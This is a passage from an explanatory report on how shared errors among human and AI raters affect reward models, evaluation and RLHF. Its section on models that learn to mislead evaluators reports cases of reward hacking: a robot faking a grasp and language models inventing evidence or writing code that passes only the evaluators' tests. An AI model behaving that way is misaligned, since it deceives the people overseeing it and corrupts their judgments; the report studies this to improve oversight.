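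The experiment supports buying one label per example when examples are cheap, because reward models can average out a large amount of random error. It does not show that they can do the same when 30 per cent of labels are wrong in a systematic way. If the wrong labels were all on pairs in which the worse answer was longer, the model would learn to favour longer answers.

More examples of the wrong kind may not help either. Shen and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of choices between a better and a worse answer. Larger training sets often did not improve the results, and models trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF scored higher than models trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

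### Why test data can need more raters

Developers also use ratings to compare finished models. Whether they should then buy more raters per item depends on how they calculate the result.

If evaluators only want each system's average score, the budget rule applies much as it does in training. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with the same budget and found that system rankings were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two.

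The answer changes if the developer measures the distance between each model's prediction and the raters' average on every item. Distances cannot be negative, so errors in the raters' average do not cancel across items. Suppose one model always predicts the target value and another is always half a point too high. With P + O = 1.5, normally distributed errors, no shared error and one rater per item, the perfect model appears to be wrong by 0.98 points on average and the other by 1.06. With 20 raters per item, the figures are 0.22 and 0.51. The difference is so much clearer with 20 raters that the developer would need about 60 per cent more ratings in total to be equally sure of it with one rater per item.

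Homan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on real datasets. They simulated a set of human ratings, one model whose answers followed the same distribution as the ratings, and a second model whose answers differed slightly. They then checked how often a significance test detected that the first model was better. For many common measures, five to ten responses per item were not enough, and for a fixed budget it could be better to collect as many as 100 per item. They contrast this with training data, for which Lin and colleagues argued in 2014 that labelling more items once each was worth more than repeating labels.

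*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of related work at Google, says that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. But for measures that check only whether a model matches the majority vote, more items generally help more than more raters. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

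These simulations treated each item's ratings as independent of other items' ratings, but the same person rates many items and brings the same tastes to each. Pandita and colleagues kept track of who gave each rating and resampled whole raters as well as items. For the average distance between a model and the raters, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity dataset. For accuracy against the majority vote on the toxicity dataset, one rater per comment remained best, but the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

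A developer should not copy these numbers directly. The DICES result uses 1,000 ratings, so 100 raters per conversation leaves only ten conversations. Ten can be enough in the simulation because the worse model makes random mistakes on every conversation. A real model may fail only on certain kinds of request, and ten conversations could easily include none of them. The simulations also define the better model as the one that reproduces the rater pool's ratings. If the pool shares an error, a model with the same error will win the comparison, and adding raters will make the result more statistically significant.

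### What published preference datasets do

Preference datasets for training have mostly favoured more examples over more raters per example. Shen and colleagues list 64,000 pairs for work on summarization and 16,000 for WebGPT, a model that answered questions using web searches. They also report that reward model accuracy for Llama 2 was still improving with 2.9 million examples. They note a more recent return to smaller, carefully annotated datasets, often with several annotators per example.

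*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset of paired answers, with each pair judged independently by three to five people. These annotators first scored each answer separately, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call two acceptable answers equal. The researchers removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much, which left 7,118. A reward model trained with these pairs and the earlier scores reached 94.1 per cent on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024.

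So a few thousand examples with several labels each can be enough to train a strong reward model. The researchers also cite earlier work in which a different 70-billion-parameter model scored above 80 per cent on the harder chat questions in RewardBench after training on the original HelpSteer2 scores, but no more than 60 per cent after training on HH-RLHF or two other datasets. They attribute the gap to data quality, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison does not show how much the extra labels contributed. A fair test would train two reward models on pairs from the same source with the same labelling budget, one on many pairs with one label each and the other on fewer pairs with several labels each, and compare them on reference items.

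Several labels per example can also show how strong a preference is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train reward models to give a larger difference in score to pairs on which raters agree more. They report that such signals let a model learn from less data. In tests with artificial preferences, where simulated response times replaced agreement, their method needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match the standard one. But if raters agree because they share a mistake, this method would teach the model that mistake more strongly.

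It is hard to find out how many distinct people rated the examples in most datasets. Pandita and colleagues point out that public benchmarks often leave out the identifiers that link each rating to a rater. Without them, nobody can tell whether 10,000 labels came from 100 people or mostly from five. A developer who buys labels from a supplier should ask for an anonymous rater identifier with each label.

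## Shared errors in ratings of AI outputs and their effect on training

The values of S used so far were either invented or taken from experiments in which people guessed quantities. Rating an AI's answers is a different task, and several studies have compared people's judgments of such answers with a more reliable source.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or getting a fact wrong. Another group scored the same texts overall from 1 to 5. Each group rated each text four times, and the researchers combined the ratings.

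In a regression of the overall score on each kind of error, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to penalize a refusal more heavily than a factual error.

The marks for factual errors also came from crowd workers, so the researchers checked them in a second experiment. They told the models to write in various styles, including cautious and assertive ones, and themselves marked about 300 of the new texts. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual error.

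| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers' marks are right, at least 16 per cent of the crowd's combined labels were wrong for texts with no style instruction, and at least 22 per cent for assertive texts. More raters would probably not have helped. If every factual error was equally hard to notice and the crowd raised no false alarms, a vote of four raters found about a fifth of the errors in texts with no style instruction, which implies that each rater noticed about 30 per cent of them. Because that is less than half, a vote of more raters would find even fewer.

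The crowd workers missed these errors although they were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. In the first experiment, they also agreed fairly well about which texts contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers checked only about 60 texts per style, so the differences between their own three figures could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large for chance to explain. They also acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models.

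More assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Confident wording may have raised the scores, or good answers may sound more confident. The researchers found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

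### Length and flattery

The crowd workers preferred longer texts until the texts became repetitive. This preference is an error only if the extra words don't help the reader. Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

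Flattery has a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found, in existing preference data, that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues later worked out mathematically when such a bias gives flattering answers a higher reward and how training then amplifies it.

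A reward model can detect length, confidence and agreement with the user, so adding more examples from the same pool of raters will not average out the raters' shared errors tied to these features.

### Errors caused by working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may start to prefer different answers, which would be another source of shared error. They report no data on whether this happens, but they make five testable predictions and outline a pilot study that would look for signs such as models offering strong emotional validation very early in an answer.

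Suppose, with invented numbers, that rested raters choose an accurate answer over a soothing one 60 per cent of the time, and strained raters only 30 per cent of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the accurate answer gets 45 per cent of the votes on average. A majority vote among many raters will then pick the soothing answer almost every time.

This can happen even if raters become strained independently, as long as strain is common throughout the job and pushes their choices in the same direction. If many raters are strained at the same time, their errors are also correlated, which lowers the effective number of raters.

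Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that there is less evidence about people who rank answers. But the same workers may move between these tasks. A pilot in which rested people rate for an hour would miss the shared error caused by strain and underestimate S. A developer could test for this error by comparing raters' average errors on reference items at the start and end of a normal shift.

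### Noise that has a direction

Random behaviour by raters does not always average out. Suppose every rater in a pool clicks at random one time in five on a scale from 0 to 100. An item that deserves 90 will then get an average of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. The raters all share this eight-point error, so averaging over more of them does not remove it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that inconsistent raters can shift results in one direction. They reanalysed a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts to an AI (not its answers) from 0 to 100. They called raters inconsistent if their scores varied nearly as much within a theme, such as self-harm, as across random sets of prompts.

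The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. In the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

The source of the 18.6 per cent is unclear. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) when they drew only from the consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Adding the two gives 18.7 per cent, but the 11 changes come from removing the consistent raters. Leaving out a random half of the raters would also change some labels, because some prompts have scores close to the cutoff of 50.

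The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so scores within a theme should vary. A careful rater who distinguishes a question about preventing self-harm from a request for self-harm methods could look less consistent than one who reacts only to the topic.

The study shows that two groups of raters differed in how strict they were, but without target values it can't show which group was more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

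The evidence that individual ratings are unstable is clearer. In another dataset, PRISM, one person rated the same friendly AI reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A rater's two scores for prompts that a researcher had judged equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

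### Choosing the best of a hundred answers

Errors matter more when a developer uses ratings to search for good answers. A simple method is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can win because it is good or because the raters overrate it, so the winner tends to be overrated.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose true quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1.5. The rating errors are also normally distributed, with the same S, P and O as in the running example. They are independent of quality and from one answer to another.

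If E is the mean squared error of a score, the scores have a variance of 1.5 + E. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is 2.51√(1.5 + E) above the average answer's. On average, a share 1.5/(1.5 + E) of that lead is real quality and the rest is error. The expected true gain is therefore

2.51 × 1.5/√(1.5 + E).

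| Raters per answer | E | Winner's lead in score | True gain | Shared error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0 | 4.69 | 2.01 | 0.67 |
| Ten | 0.65 | 3.68 | 2.57 | 0.86 |
| Endless | 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 0.89 |
| Perfect ratings | 0 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 0 |

The true gain is about 2.0 points with one rater, about 2.7 with an unlimited number of raters from the pool, and about 3.1 with perfect ratings. Ten raters are enough to get most of the improvement possible with this pool.

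The last column rises as the developer adds raters, although S stays the same. With one rater, an answer often wins because of that rater's private errors. As averaging removes those errors, the shared error has more influence on which answer wins.

### When searching harder makes the result worse

If the rating errors are normally distributed, the true gain keeps growing as the developer samples more answers. It may not keep growing if a few answers are badly overrated.

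Suppose the pool overrates one answer in 50 by five points and makes no other shared error. S is 25/50 = 0.5, the same as before. With unlimited raters, the highest-rated of ten answers has a true gain of about 1.6 points, the same as with normally distributed errors. But the highest-rated of 100 has a true gain of only about 1.1 points, compared with 2.7 for normally distributed errors. A hundred answers include two overrated ones on average, and an overrated answer gets the highest rating about 84 per cent of the time.

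More raters don't help in this case. A single rater per answer would give a true gain of about 1.2 points, slightly more than an unlimited number would, because the rater's individual errors sometimes raise a sound answer's rating above those of the overrated answers.

Researchers call it overoptimization when the score continues to rise while true quality falls. Developers cannot tell from the size of S alone how soon this will begin. Those who plan to select from many answers should also look at the largest errors in the pilot and what the overrated answers have in common.

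### Models that learn to mislead their evaluators

Training a language model on human feedback is a more powerful search than best-of-100, because the model can learn what earns high scores and produce more of it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the method in Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gives an early example from robotics. Evaluators watched pairs of video clips and chose the behaviour closer to the goal. A robot meant to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A hundred evaluators watching the same clip would all have seen it from the same angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines that made depth easier to judge.

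Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models learn to mislead people in a similar way. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

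The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of answers to such questions, and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
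| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgments that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Evaluators who made more mistakes after | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Most evaluators became less accurate, so the effect was not due to a few gullible ones.

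Training can change whether a majority vote helps. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and each rater approved 41.0 per cent of them, a majority of eleven raters would approve 27 per cent. If each rater's approval rate rose to 65.1 per cent, the majority would approve 85 per cent. A developer who chose the number of raters based on their errors on the original model's answers would therefore have a number that no longer suits the trained model.

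The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

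Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers. These models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The programming model's reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, not on human ratings. The researchers chose these tests after watching how evaluators checked code. The reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63). The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the study doesn't show how often people would be misled by current models or if they had longer to check.

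### Ensembles of reward models

A language model can exploit a reward model in more ways than it could exploit the ratings the reward model learned from. The reward model learns errors from the pool of raters and also makes its own, because it has seen a limited number of examples. Its own errors are likely to be larger on answers unlike those examples, and training moves the language model towards such answers whenever they score well. The scores stay uncorrected unless the developer collects new ratings.

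One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, much as one would average several raters. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random numbers used in training. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

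They also swapped 25 per cent of the training labels at random, then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. Using the lowest score in the ensemble or penalizing disagreement among its reward models prevented overoptimization, but averaging the scores did not. The ensembles' final results were up to about 75 per cent better than those of single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

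However, the experiment could not include errors shared by human raters. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, labelled the training data in place of people, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. If that model had learned a human bias towards long answers, long answers would have counted as better. The labelling errors that the researchers added were random, so averaging can remove them.

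Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. But two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. The errors they didn't share mattered little on familiar answers and much more when the developer selected answers for high scores.

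Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single models, and worked best when each member came from a different pretraining run. But the language models still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too long when the researchers trained for quality and too short when they trained for factual accuracy, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one case, every reward model in an ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

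Taking the lowest score doesn't help if all the members overrate an answer. Nor does penalizing disagreement, because the members agree.

Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles require or made them more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three separate outputs instead of three complete models, and also reduced overoptimization. It, too, treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other approaches, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models or combining specialized components within one. If all the members of an ensemble learn from labels by the same pool of raters, they can still learn the same human errors.

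Using a separate reward model to check progress has the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues describe how Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in two and trained a reward model on each part. They used one to train a language model and the other to measure its progress. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the language model moved further from its starting point. The divergence came from errors that only the first reward model had. An error present in both parts of the data would have raised both scores.

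## Reducing shared error by changing the raters or the task

Adding raters from the same pool leaves the shared error S unchanged. A second pool can lower it if the two pools don't make all the same mistakes.

To calculate the benefit, split S into two parts. Let U be the part common to every pool that the developer might hire, and G the part specific to one pool, which might come from its training or its instructions. Then S = U + G. If the developer divides R raters equally among k pools and averages all their ratings,

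mean squared error = U + G/k + (P + O)/R.

This assumes that the errors specific to each pool average to zero over the possible pools and are independent of the other pools' errors. Suppose U = 0.2 and G = 0.3, which add up to the S of 0.5 in the running example.

| Raters | Pools | U | G/k | (P + O)/R | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.515 |
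| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Endless | Endless | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Ten raters from two pools do slightly better than a hundred from one.

Adding the second pool can reduce error even if it is worse than the first. With many raters in each pool, the average of the two has an error of U + (G₁ + G₂)/4, which is lower than the first pool's U + G₁ as long as G₂ is less than three times G₁.

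If setting up a pool costs C per item and each rating costs c, the same reasoning as for repeat ratings gives the best number of raters per pool as √(C(P + O)/(cG)). This is about seven when a new pool costs as much per item as ten ratings. For the cost of 34 ratings, including setup, two pools of seven raters have an error of 0.46, compared with 0.56 for one pool of 24.

### Measuring how much two pools share

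To estimate U and G, the developer has raters from both pools score the same reference items in the pilot. The mean product of two raters' errors estimates U + G if the raters belong to the same pool and U if they belong to different pools. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of G.

The developer can also estimate G without target values. Half the mean squared difference between two raters' scores estimates P + O within a pool and G + P + O across pools. In the example, these would be 1.5 and 1.8, and subtracting the first from the second gives a G of 0.3. The developer can therefore compare several candidate pools on ordinary items at low cost. But a small G, like high agreement within a pool, doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. An estimate from two pools is also weak evidence about a third.

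### Why different people make the same mistakes

Broomell and Budescu modeled why judges' opinions correlate. In their model, each judge takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical test results, and adds random noise. Opinions correlate more strongly when there are more cues, when the cues correlate with one another, and when the judges weight them similarly. Opinions correlate less when judges rely heavily on a few cues or when their judgments are noisy. The correlation between the cues was a central factor.

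Raters who use different cues can still share errors if the cues are correlated. Suppose one rater judges proofs by how fluently they read and another by how confident they sound. If fluency and confidence correlate at 0.8, the model gives a correlation of 0.8/(1 + δ) between the raters' scores, where δ is the variance of a rater's noise divided by the variance of the cue-based part of her score. With δ = 0.25, the correlation is 0.64. If flawed proofs tend to be both fluent and confident, both raters will overrate them.

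Recruiting people of another age or nationality may therefore leave U unchanged, because readers in many countries will find the same proof fluent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated images, audio and text from human work. They often did no better than chance, and they consistently leaned towards judging the AI's work to be human. Pools that differ in demographics are more useful when the target is what a varied group of users prefers. For catching errors of fact or logic, it makes more sense to use pools that check answers in different ways.

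Broomell and Budescu also quote earlier researchers who trace agreement among experts to common training, shared data and similar methods. The developer controls some of these causes. If all the pools receive the same rating guide, a mistake in the guide becomes part of U. If two people write separate guides for two pools, a mistake in one guide becomes part of G, and averaging the pools halves it.

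A cheaper option is to ask the same people in a different way. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared asking in more ways with asking more experts, using estimates of how strongly quantities correlate. Both improved accuracy, but adding experts generally helped much more.

### Changing the task

U remains however large the pool of raters is, so lowering it requires a different task or a different kind of rater. AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing rules that lead to good results even though the people who follow them have flaws. It asks how to use raters' judgments so that the model produces good outputs, when the model is more expert at the task than the raters and any AI systems that help them. AISI lists giving raters more time, discussion and AI help among the things that still need testing.

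Most changes to the task make each rating more expensive. If a change doubles the cost of a rating, the same budget pays for half as many raters, which adds (P + O)/R to the error. The change is worthwhile only if it lowers S by more than that. In the running example, it would have to lower S by more than 0.15 if the developer started with ten raters, or by more than 0.05 if they started with 30.

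**More time** should help when raters miss errors that they would find with a longer look. Tan and colleagues asked 136 people to tell real photographs, such as pictures of damaged goods, from AI-generated ones. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0 per cent of the time. The slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6 per cent. Thinking longer probably didn't make people less accurate, and the researchers interpret a slow answer as a sign that the person can't tell whether the image is real. A proper test would assign the time at random. Still, people often got the hard images wrong when they could take as long as they liked.

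**Expert raters** should reduce errors that come from missing knowledge, but their common training can give them other shared errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an aether despite a lack of evidence for it. A second physicist from that period would have been unlikely to catch the first one's error.

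**Tools and tests** should help most when wrong answers look right, because raters can then rely on a result instead of an impression. The clearest evidence comes from AI raters. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with and without a reference answer. On the harder questions, every model without the reference accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

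A bad tool can increase shared error if raters trust it. Tan and colleagues also tested three programs designed to detect AI-generated images. The programs caught 0, 1.2 and 9.2 per cent of the fakes, while people caught 65.4 per cent. Raters who relied on such a program would all miss the same images.

**Splitting a judgment into parts** should reduce errors that come from an overall impression. Suppose that only 30 per cent of raters notice the gap in a proof when they read it as a whole, so a majority of five catches it 16 per cent of the time. The developer then asks about each of the proof's 12 steps separately. If each rater catches the faulty step 70 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a sound step 2 per cent of the time, a majority of five will catch the fault 84 per cent of the time and reject only about one sound proof in a thousand. In this invented example, splitting could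 turn an item that misleads most raters into one where voting helps. It won't help if the problem is a missing case that belongs to none of the steps.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried an automated version that broke a model's answer into short factual claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and had another model combine the results. It was no more accurate than asking a model directly. More generally, Bowkis and colleagues warn that the uncertainties about the parts may be correlated. If the same misunderstanding affects the checks on several steps, passing all those checks is weaker evidence than it seems.

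**Discussion** should reduce private errors, and it can reduce shared ones if the few raters who see a problem can show it to the rest. If each of five raters has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the gap, the chance that at least one does is 83 per cent. The group will do far better than a vote if a rater who notices the gap always persuades the others, but it will never catch the gap if the others always persuade that rater. AISI cites research in which discussion had a large effect on a group's accuracy, but asks whether it would improve the training of AI. A developer who tries it should record everyone's rating before the discussion as well as after, since only the earlier ratings are independent.

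### Two studies of AI assistance

An AI assistant can supply knowledge that raters lack, but if all the raters see the same assistant's mistakes, they may all repeat them. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people can judge a model's answers with that model's help.

In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They estimated the probability of each answer, questioned an OpenAI model, and then revised their estimates. (The paper names GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5 in another.) They knew the model was usually right, and its initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already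 believes.

People were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, but they would have reached 75 per cent by copying its initial answers. Those who read both arguments finished at 73 per cent and the others at 69 per cent, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, although this comparison was unplanned. Telling people about a possible bonus of £6 made no significant difference.

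In 72 conversations, people ended up with the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would be less useful against a model that has learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers, like the one Wen and colleagues trained.

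In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, spent about 20 minutes on online research, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

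The group with the research questions got 73 per cent right and the group without them 74 per cent, so the questions again gave no overall advantage. Among the first 67 people, those with the research questions did significantly worse, at 72 against 74 per cent. The other 39 received $15 for every correct answer and slightly different instructions, and among them the two groups did not differ significantly. The research questions may have been part of the problem, as experts thought that only about 40 per cent of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

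Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including among those paid for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Everyone in the experiment had given their own view first, but this did not prevent the increase in confidence.

Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied more. Two got 87.5 and 89.6 per cent right, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two got only 50 and 58 per cent. The group is very small, but the result matters when averaging raters. If five people all accept the answers of a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, their majority is no more accurate than the model. But if they work alone instead, each is right 73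 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 87 per cent of the time.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, from 2022, was more encouraging, finding that people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if the conversation went beyond one exchange. This suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This approach works only while people know things that the model doesn't. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues fits this explanation. Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

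Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help, on questions with two possible answers, so more elaborate methods may do better. A developer can test an assistant by having one group of raters score the reference items with it and another group score them without it, then comparing the groups on both S and individual accuracy.

### AI raters as another pool

An AI model can also rate answers, but asking one model many times is like asking one person many times. Zhang and Martinez collected ten ratings of each item from each of seven models. On the easier questions, a model's ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would have been worth less than two.

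Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten openly available models judging which of two answers was better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The value for forecasts in the next table comes from putting that correlation into the formula for the effective number of raters.

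| Source | AI raters | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | One model, asked ten times | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models | 1.2 |
| Kohli | Nine models | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Ten models | 3.5 |

Choosing models from different companies made little difference to shared error in Kohli's study. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models in the same family and 0.39 between models in different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time on the main task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered hundreds of models, found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

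A panel can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but on average 87 per cent of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer.

People may be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models' labels are worth. However, the study used the majority label of 100 people as the truth, which makes people look more independent than they are and may count a model as wrong when it is right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has a similar problem. It found that two different kinds of AI judge departed from human labels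 in the same places, but could not determine whether the cause was the judges' training, disagreement among the human raters, or unwritten conventions.

For a developer who already has human raters, the important question is whether models make the same errors as people. In Tan and colleagues' study of photographs, the correlation between two models' correctness on each image was 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. Some of the gap may be due to noise, because few people judged each image. Both groups also did poorly on the most realistic fakes. People caught 48.5 per cent of them, about as many as they would by guessing, and models caught 5.9 per cent.

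Suppose an AI rater is as accurate as the average of ten people in the running example, with a mean squared error of 0.65. Averaging the AI's score with the ten people's average gives a mean squared error of (0.65 + 0.65 + 2M)/4, where M is the mean product of their errors. If M is 0.2, this is 0.425, which is lower than the error of a hundred people from one pool. If M is 0.5, it is 0.575. The pilot can measure M on the same reference items as everything else.

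AI raters can also show where human ratings are most needed. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27 per cent of the cases where two AI judges disagreed, compared with about 3 per cent of the cases where the judges agreed. Sending people only the items that the AI judges disagree on would save money, but it would miss the errors that the judges share, which made up about two thirds of their errors.

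### Arguments that survive human error

Another approach is to limit the harm from whatever shared error remains. AISI researcher Geoffrey Irving developed this approach for debate, in which one AI argues for a claim, another argues against it, and people answer the smaller questions on which the argument depends. He proposes assuming that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, such as 1 per cent, but that we don't know which ones.

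Alice is the AI that defends the claim, and Bob is the AI that attacks it. Bob may replace human answers with whatever he likes, up to an allowed fraction of the questions. If that fraction is 1% and there are 1,000 equally likely questions, he can replace ten answers. If Alice's case rests on a single human answer, Bob replaces it and wins. If she has 30 separate lines of support, each sufficient alone and each resting on a different answer, he can't defeat them all. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors within the limit.

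Bob can't write down in advance what he would do with every question, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it arises. Testing the copy on random questions shows whether it rejects too many answers.

The main objection is that the fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions they are asked. People might wrongly answer 1 per cent of the questions they normally see, but trained debaters could learn to ask mostly questions from that 1 per cent. The developer could instead measure errors on the questions debaters ask, which are easy to collect. It would then have to show that people rarely get those wrong, and measure again whenever further training changes the questions.

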